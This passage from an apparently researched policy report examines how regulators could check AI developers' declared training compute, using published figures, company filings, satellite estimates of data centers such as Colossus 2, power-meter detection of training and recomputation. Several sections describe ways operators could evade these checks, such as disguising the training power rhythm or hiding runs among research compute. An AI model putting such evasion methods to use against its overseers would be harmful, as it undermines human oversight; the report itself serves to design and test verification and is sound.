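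DeepSeek ran most of the heavy calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. Measured against that doubled peak, utilization was only 17 percent, or 23 percent against the lower 8-bit peak of 1.51 × 10^15 FLOP/s that Denain and Wu use. A low figure is plausible because DeepSeek kept some operations at higher precision and had to move a lot of data between chips. But an outsider who knew the chip-hours and the number format, and assumed the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization, would have estimated between 5.7 and 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about two to three times too much. Wrongly assuming 16-bit training would have halved that estimate and brought it closer to the actual figure.

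Agreement between the two counts is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek supplied nearly all the inputs. Outsiders can confirm the number of parameters by downloading the model, but they cannot count the training tokens. If DeepSeek had really used twice the tokens and twice the chip-hours, and halved both in its report, the implied utilization would be the same. A lie about only one quantity could also pass this check, since with the token count fixed, any number of chip-hours from 1.8 to 6.2 million implies a utilization between 15 and 50 percent. The published hours may not be a separate measurement, because they exactly equal 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by a rounded rate that the report also gives, 180,000 hours per trillion tokens.

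DeepSeek's cost figure caused more controversy than its compute figure. The technical report multiplies 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million. When the company became famous in January 2025, many people took this for the full cost of developing the model. Outside analysts objected that DeepSeek must have spent far more, and some put its stock of chips in the tens of thousands. These objections are compatible with the report's figure, because the report says that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and a company can own 20,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for a final run.

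The dispute matters for a bond because the number of chips limits how far the declaration could understate the compute. DeepSeek-V3 would have crossed the European threshold only if its training run had used three times the published compute. Doing that on 2,048 chips in the 54 days of the main stage would have required 53 percent utilization even at the doubled 8-bit speed, which is unlikely. If the company could have used 10,000 chips, this argument fails, and a test based on a Confident estimate would then catch a threefold understatement only about a quarter of the time.

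The comparison also cannot detect work that neither count includes. DeepSeek improved the model's reasoning using data generated by another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, but its table of chip-hours has no separate line for generating that data. European rules would require a provider to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but an outsider cannot tell how much of this data there was.

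### Most research compute goes elsewhere

Final training runs account for a small share of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on such compute in 2024. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 percent of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year and 12.3 percent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

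The numerators are outside estimates. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's training total, and the 90 percent interval for its cost is $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu also measure spending rather than FLOP. Because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, the final runs' share of total FLOP is probably higher than their share of total cost.

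When a final run uses a small share of a company's research compute, the company can easily hide under-declaration among legitimate activities. A company that devotes 10 percent of its research compute to a final run could double that run by cutting its other research by a ninth, without changing its total spending or chip use. It could also describe part of the training as exploratory research, which the European rules exclude from the declaration. To detect either method, the tester would have to know what the chips were used for.

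Company accounts can still give an upper limit on a training run's compute. If Z.ai had spent its entire $216 million on a single run, at $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, it could have performed about 1 × 10^26 FLOP. A claim of 5 × 10^26 would therefore be false, or at least need an explanation, such as hardware the company owned. Denain and Wu call stock market filings their best source so far and expect more of them from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. Companies risk legal penalties if they mislead investors in these filings, so the figures are harder to fake than those in a blog post.

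### Developers disclose little, and often less than before

DeepSeek-V3 is unusually well documented. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 releases of downloadable models from 17 families against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Only two releases fully reported the compute of the final run, and only two fully reported the training time. Nineteen gave the type and number of chips, and 37 gave the amount of data.

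The criteria are strict enough that Meta's report on Llama 3.1 received no credit for stating a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because it doesn't explain how Meta measured or estimated the figure. Such a number is still useful to a tester. The high score for data size also means that outsiders can usually apply 6 × P × D to a downloadable model, although they have to trust the developer's token count.

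Developers often disclose less about newer releases. Islam and Zaman compared each release with its predecessor and found that the overall score fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the compute criteria, they recorded ten losses and six gains. DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 for each of its first three releases, then 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. Some of these losses may have occurred only because a newer report did not say that earlier details still applied. The study does not cover the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which matter most for a compute threshold and have no downloadable version to inspect.

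Developers have commercial reasons to withhold information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company hesitated to publish data on its models' progress because this shows competitors more clearly where it stands. A regulator could ask for confidential figures instead, but then the public could no longer repeat the test.

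When closed developers do disclose information about training compute, their statements tend to be vague. Anthropic told a writer quoted in Willison (2025) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reach 10^26 FLOP and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If this means $20 million to $50 million, for chips similar to the H800 at $1.50 to $3 an hour and 30 to 50 percent utilization, the compute was between 7 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is below 10^26 FLOP, consistent with Anthropic's statement, but the European threshold falls within it.

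In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a broader statement. He said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply in the same discussion points out that, since he said only "most", the company's largest models could have used more. The statement would be nearly useless as a bonded declaration because it doesn't say which models it covers, so no estimate for a single model could prove it false.

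### Why estimates from benchmark scores drift

For closed models, benchmark scores are often the best public evidence of training compute, and they are hard to hide once customers can use the model. The least reliable step is converting scores into compute with a curve fitted to earlier models. The conversion works only if the new model gets about as much capability from each training operation as those models did.

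Reinforcement learning has already changed the relationship between pretraining and test scores once. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason longer before answering. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2 that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. An estimate of compute from test scores would therefore depend on which tests the tester chose.

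Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and researchers have long used it to forecast the results of larger runs. It does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article in which Anthropic published its own loss curve. It therefore cannot reveal compute that a developer moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

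Pretraining loss has also stopped following its old trend. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on a private collection of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them for the evaluation organization METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of this loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. A tester who assumed the old relation between loss and compute still held would conclude that OpenAI's training runs had suddenly become vastly larger.

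The runs may have grown, but we can't tell by how much from the curve alone. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing. If better algorithms were mostly responsible instead, the same curve could have come from much less compute. A tester needs to know which explanation is true, and only the developer knows.

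Better algorithms raise compute estimates based on scores, which harms honest developers. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from algorithms. His claim is also an unverified declaration, though it gives Anthropic little regulatory advantage, since the company has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. If he is right and a curve drawn from older models overestimates a new model's compute by a factor of three, the false-alarm rate for a Likely estimate rises from 1 percent to 6 percent. If the curve is off by a factor of ten, the rate is 25 percent.

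The tester could correct the curve using recent models with known compute, but few developers now publish such figures. A correction based on the industry average would fail for a developer that is much more efficient than its competitors, as Anthropic believes itself to be. The test would then flag the company with the best algorithms, while an inefficient company could leave a good deal of compute undeclared without being flagged, because its scores would be mediocre. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use would provide no scores for it.

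## Estimating a data center from satellite images, permits and filings

Outsiders can observe a large data center even when the developer using it keeps its token count private. Epoch AI can usually use satellite images and public documents to estimate the power supplied to a site's computers to within a factor of 1.4. In January 2026, such an estimate was precise enough to refute Elon Musk's claim that his company was running a gigawatt training cluster. These estimates are almost no help in checking a declared training run, because the same site could now pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three hours.

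### From fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* begins with finding the site. Most leads come from news reports, company announcements and social media, but staff find some sites by looking through satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

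The next step is to count and measure the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the cooling limits how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted formulas that predict how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

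IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical power available to the computers. The cooling system needs capacity beyond IT power because it also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies. The whole facility's power is about 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and about 1.4 times for other operators.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 meters across. The formula gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

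The last step estimates the number of chips from the site's power. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Each chip needs more than its own rated power, because servers also contain memory, ordinary processors and network equipment. Epoch AI typically multiplies the rated power by 1.74 to account for this. A site with 200 MW of IT power and chips rated at 1.2 kW would therefore hold about 96,000 chips.

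Epoch AI expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed. It compares chips by their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, which for the H100 is 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 96,000 B200s would be about 240,000 H100-equivalents.

Permits help check estimates made from satellite images. Operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators, which lists their number and size. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though at the largest sites it is increasingly lower. Epoch AI compared six estimates, from different sources, of the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

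### How large the errors are

Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it could only compare the model's estimate with another figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Further analysis suggested that 80 percent of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

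These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it after comparing it with the reference cases, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans on the outside.

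If the factor of 1.4 is right and the errors follow the same kind of bell curve as before, a tester who accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag any operator that claims more than 1.84 times the estimated power. This would catch 62 percent of operators that claim twice their true capacity and 97 percent of those that claim three times their true capacity. A bond would have to be 1.6 times the gain to deter the twofold claim. For a developer that declares half its training compute, the bond had to be 11 times the gain, even with one of Epoch AI's Confident estimates.

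Physical evidence is also much more expensive to fake than a number in a press release. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion going to land, buildings and utilities and the rest to computers and networks. To look 100 MW larger, an operator could put up a building with working coolers but no chips, which would cost up to $1.2 billion.

### What pictures add to announcements

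The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements with what was visible on the ground. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not a fully independent review of the method. However, its two cases rely mainly on pictures that anyone can inspect.

The first case is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before confirms it. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", and a bond on construction milestones would have to define such terms. The data center's promised opening date also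 slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

The second case is Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Its permits covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Estimating compute is much harder than counting turbines. Epoch AI's calculations of the site's power ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published figure of 300 MW but is too wide to test it.

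Power supply is not conclusive either, because operators may install more capacity than they use. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that by May 2026 the site had 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from its 12 turbines.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images show little about the number, type or power consumption of chips in a data center. The Federation of American Scientists largely agrees about anything inside the building and recommends images mainly for tracking construction. Once a building is finished, its surroundings change little, and parked cars show only that staff are present. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, though this is little compared with a bond of hundreds of millions.

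### Colossus 2: a gigawatt announced too early

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built a second and larger data center in Memphis. On January 17, 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Epoch AI responded two days later with a satellite picture. As Tom's Hardware reported, the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run its advertised 550,000 Nvidia chips at full power even in winter. Epoch AI expected it to reach a gigawatt in May.

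The model's error cannot explain a gap this large. Even if the coolers could remove twice as much heat as predicted, they would support at most 700 MW. Musk might have meant the power of the whole facility, but at Epoch AI's usual 1.4 ratio of facility power to IT power, a gigawatt facility has 714 MW of IT power, still slightly above that limit.

SpaceX's own figures later supported Epoch AI. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, covers events up to May 2026. It lists about 1.0 GW of "compute power" for the two Colossus sites combined, at least four months after Musk claimed a gigawatt for one of them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the prospectus on each phase at the newer site. The first cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW, and the second had another 110,000 chips and 220 MW. A further phase would add at least 220,000 chips and more than 400 MW. Epoch AI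 believes that only the first cluster was running in January.

Outside estimates of the site fall into two groups, depending on whether the analysts had seen these numbers:

| Date | Estimate for Colossus 2 | Relation to the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | SemiAnalysis: about 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 chips | Before |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI: facility will pass 1 GW in February 2026 | Before |
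| January 2026 | Epoch AI: about 350 MW of cooling, 1 GW by May | Before |
| August 2026 | Epoch AI: IT power of 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June | Fitted to it |
| Early December 2026 | Epoch AI: IT power of 1,246 MW | After |

The best evidence for the method is the oldest estimate, from *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, which the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2025, well before the prospectus. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22 of that year and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW. SpaceX later reported 210 MW for the first cluster. This is only one success, at a site where the cooling was unusually visible.

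Epoch AI's figures from August 2026 are not independent of SpaceX's prospectus, so they do not count as further successes. Epoch AI read the prospectus's power figures as covering only the AI servers and added its standard 14 percent for other computing equipment. This calculation reproduces every figure in that row: 210 × 1.14 = 239, (210 + 220) × 1.14 = 490, and (210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946. If SpaceX had overstated its power by a tenth, Epoch AI's headline figures would also have been a tenth too high.

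Epoch AI still needed the images to judge whether SpaceX had completed the last phase, which the prospectus described as a future expansion. By mid-June, Epoch AI could see enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. A tester checking SpaceX's declaration should use those two figures rather than 946 MW.

Forecasts proved less reliable than measurements. In November, Epoch AI forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that the facility would pass a gigawatt in February 2026. In the later timeline, IT power was 490 MW on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15, or about 690 and 1,320 MW for the whole facility. The facility therefore passed a gigawatt between those dates, which fits the January forecast of May but is at least a month later than the November forecast. A bond should depend on what a site has on a stated date rather than on a forecast.

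Musk's claim was false by a wide margin in January but roughly true five months later, so a tester who first looked in the summer would have found nothing wrong. The forfeiture rule would have to specify the date, the quantity (IT power or facility power) and whether equipment counts when the operator installs it or when it runs. Musk's announcement specified none of these clearly, and with money at stake he could have disputed all of them.

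Cooling can also make an honest operator appear to declare too little. In January, Colossus 2 had 350 MW of cooling but, by Epoch AI's later account, only 239 MW of IT power in use, because SpaceX was installing coolers before chips. A truthful declaration of 239 MW would have been well below the estimate from the images. The 1.84 rule would have allowed the difference, but a stricter rule might not have.

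The site's listed capacity has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed 946 MW on November 6, behind an Amazon site in Indiana with 1,037 MW. About a month later, Epoch AI listed 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The 300 MW increase may not have happened within that month, because Epoch AI updates its records only when new images or filings appear.

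On December 6 Musk wrote that Colossus 2's IT power would double within about 30 days, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item. That implies roughly 2.5 GW, while Epoch AI had projected in August that the site would reach 1.5 GW in February 2027. This claim would be easier to test because it gives a quantity and a rough deadline, so an image from early January could support or refute it.

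### Why capacity cannot check a training run

Capacity sets only an upper limit on the compute a training run can use, so estimating it can expose an exaggeration like Musk's but is almost no help in checking a developer that wants to stay below a legal threshold.

Epoch AI's August estimate gives Colossus 2 a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization:

- 2.2 × 10^21 × 0.4 = 8.8 × 10^20 FLOP/s
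- 10^25 ÷ (8.8 × 10^20) = 11,400 seconds, or about 3 hours and 10 minutes
- 8.8 × 10^20 × 90 days (7.78 million seconds) = 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP

The site could therefore pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 3 hours and the American threshold of 10^26 in 32 hours. Suppose a developer trains a model there with 10^26 FLOP and declares 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. The undeclared compute is 1.3 percent of what the site could do in 90 days, so the satellite images are compatible with almost any declaration.

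More accurate pictures would not help, because the upper limit that capacity sets on compute is hundreds of times above the threshold. Again assuming 40 percent utilization, capacity alone could prove that a developer stayed below 10^25 FLOP over 90 days only if the site had fewer than about 1,600 H100-equivalents, which would fit in a server room drawing roughly 2 MW. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite pictures best suited to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, which are too large for capacity alone to prove this.

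Evidence of actual use narrows the range only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of maintenance and idle time. Thermal pictures might narrow the estimate for individual sites. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish warm areas as small as 3.5 meters across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing whether such pictures show activity at data centers. But chips give off the same kind of heat whether they are training a model or answering questions. Heat also doesn't show which company is using the chips, and Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2.

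### Horinger: an estimate with less help from the owner

SpaceX disclosed its chips and its power. Estimating a data center is much harder without such disclosures, as it is for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of the site.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the northern zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't house powerful AI chips and left them out. An estimate based on floor area would have included them. The four remaining buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

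Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One picture shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some fans have colored ghost images around them because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments while the blades turn. Three buildings showed such signs, and Epoch AI expected the fourth to open in December.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the power use of the three operating buildings at 170 MW. It gets this figure by multiplying their capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger development area. This assumes that Huawei's buildings match the area average, but they could be full or half empty.

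The chips are also inferred. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled the racks with the chips it was selling four months before each building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000). They checked this against their estimate of Huawei's sales. Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of all the 910Cs sold, which is plausible for a flagship site. This check can rule out absurd answers but can't distinguish 50,000 chips from 100,000.

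The estimate is especially sensitive to the type of chip, which pictures of the roof can't reveal. Colossus 2 gets about 1,180 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while Horinger gets about 480. If Huawei had secretly filled the three buildings with Nvidia's B200s and B300s, the same 170 MW would have supported about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the interval.

The result is still useful for comparing countries. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7 percent of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's newer figure for the American site lowers the share to 5.5 percent. Even the top of the interval is less than a tenth of Colossus 2. The uncertainty matters little for a declared training run, because at 40 percent utilization Horinger would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than two days at the central estimate and in about four days at the bottom of the interval.

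## Experiments with meters and recomputation inside the data center

Instruments inside a data center can detect training that satellite pictures would miss, but they are much worse at measuring how much compute that training used. In simulations, a meter on the power supply detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Rerunning random pieces of a declared training run can confirm that the developer carried it out. The most complete design for checking a developer's total compute has not been built.

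For experiments inside the data center, the operator has to admit inspectors and their equipment, and the public can no longer repeat the test. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, distinguishes two uses for such access. Inspectors can monitor chips to catch forbidden work while it runs, and they can audit declared training runs afterwards to catch false declarations.

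### The rhythm of training

A large training run consists of many short steps. In each step, thousands of chips process a batch of data at high power, then exchange results before any of them can continue. Their power draw falls during the exchange. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern with a published model of training loads, in which power drops by about 30 percent roughly once a second. Chips that answer users' questions don't show this synchronized pattern, because requests start and finish at different times.

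The beat wanders, since every step waits for the slowest chip, and one overheated chip can slow the whole run for hours. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of simulated runs with a steady beat but only 23 percent when the beat typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and measure the strength of 23 frequencies in each.
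2. Find the path through the pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for every jump from one frequency to another.
3. Report training if the path's average score exceeds a threshold that only 1 percent of recordings without a large training run exceed.

This method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, even with the largest drift. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33 percent.

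An operator may try to disguise the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight general ways to do this at 46 settings, and the method still caught at least 95 percent of runs at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings.

Training usually lasts for weeks, though, so a verifier can combine weak evidence from many recordings. For each recording, Kimpson and colleagues calculate p, roughly the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into the factor 1 ÷ (2√p). At an honest facility, this factor averages 1. The verifier multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording in the top 1 percent contributes a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough to raise it. If the recordings are independent, an honest facility has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering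 the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Three of 2,000 simulated honest days produced a false alarm, close to the intended 0.1 percent. More time would not catch all the remaining runs, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up at all. However, in a small experiment, training with this disguise needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality. The model had only 30 million parameters, so the extra compute needed for a leading model could be quite different.

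The 0.1 percent false-alarm rate applies to a single continuous test. A verifier that started a new test every day, to catch runs that begin later, would raise at least one false alarm at an honest facility in about 31 percent of years.

With these rates, a bond of about 1.15 times the gain from cheating would deter it, compared with 11 times for the best public estimates of training compute. But the bond would have to cover a promise that the site does no large-scale training at all, because the meter detects a repeating schedule and can't show how large a run is or whether the operator declared it. Some other repetitive work, and even a chip's own power controls, can produce a similar rhythm. All the recordings were synthetic, and Kimpson and colleagues had to write their own model of how chips draw power during inference. They haven't yet checked it against a real facility.

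### Measured current from one chip

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Later experiments provide some initial figures, but they tested only a small number of chips.

The cheapest approach uses sensors already in the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine built-in measurements once per second and identified training with about 98 percent accuracy. But the operator could falsify these measurements, because its software reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads and told training, question-answering and non-AI work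 apart with 97 percent accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the chip's update of the model's parameters. When training was disguised in one way that was new to the detector, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent, until they added a rule that looks for the update itself.

In Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the verifier records the current a chip draws while doing its declared work and later flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need to anticipate disguises. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million parameters. On the test day, the chip's declared inference (answering requests) contained 188 usable episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. Kimpson's count of detections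 includes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred, and ran inference for only 28.5 minutes. Having no alarms in 28.5 minutes of inference is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 per hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the monitor would falsely flag a busy chip doing only declared work.

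The baseline recording is another weak point. In a rough check, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days when it used baselines that Kimpson recorded on a single day. With one faulty baseline, it missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working. A verifier would have to supervise the baseline recording and regularly test the monitor with known training.

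### Why an alarm should start an inspection

One alarm every 8.8 hours is about 1,000 a year for a single chip. A site with 10,000 chips would have 10 million a year, or one every three seconds. If the operator forfeited its bond at each alarm, no honest company could take part.

Kimpson's monitor also responds to any undeclared work, not just training. It was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

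Combining alarms from many chips would remove most of the false ones. If a false alarm lasts about ten seconds, an honest site with 10,000 chips would have around three chips in alarm at any moment. Hiding 10^25 FLOP within a year takes about 800 H100s at 40 percent utilization. Nobody has tested a rule that ignores alarms on fewer than 100 chips at once, but at these numbers it would miss few large runs, and independent errors would almost never trigger it. A software update that changed the power draw of every chip would still trigger it.

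Even then, somebody has to find out what happened. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a technical mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, deterrence weakens, but if verifiers treat every fault as cheating, the agreement collapses. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. For a compute bond, it might have three stages:

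1. The operator explains the alarm from its job records within a fixed time.
2. The verifier reruns a random sample of the recorded work and compares the results.
3. If the results don't match, or the operator refuses access, a review panel decides whether to take the bond.

Refusal has to count against the operator, because otherwise a company with something to hide would always refuse.

If an honest site has ten alarms a year that need an inspection, and one inspection in 1,000 wrongly blames the operator, the site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its bond unfairly. If the alarms catch 87 percent of hidden runs and inspections confirm 90 percent of those, the final detection rate is 78 percent, and a bond of 1.3 times the gain is enough.

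### Why power does not reveal the total

Since every operation uses energy, an electricity meter might seem to give the total directly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why it gives only a loose limit. Over any period:

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

The meter measures only the energy used. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

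Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 and calculated how much hidden work even a perfect meter could not rule out. The upper limit is 1.16 times what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. The extremes behind this limit may not all be achievable together in practice, but they also found a disguised schedule that hides at least 0.41 times the full-speed amount. With further information and restrictions, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the upper limit falls to 0.059.

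The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 60 days had a full-speed capacity of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the same ratios held there, the meter alone could miss up to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. In the most restricted case it could miss at most 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.059 of capacity, which would rule out a hidden run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At a site the size of Colossus 2, however, the same fraction of capacity over 90 days is about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

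### Rerunning parts of a declared run

Recomputation tests whether a declared run is real. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early version for AI treaties. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's parameters, and inspectors would later check whether the declared training could have produced them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes both rerunning declared work and continuously monitoring chips. It would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

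Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, combine recomputation with a deposit. Their system is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model and want to know that it did the work:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and every setting of the training run.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and publishes a hash that fixes all the saved states.
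3. A random draw, which the provider can't predict, selects some of the intervals.
4. A committee reruns each selected interval from its saved starting state and compares the outcome with the saved end state.
5. If any selected interval fails, the provider loses its payment and part or all of its deposit.

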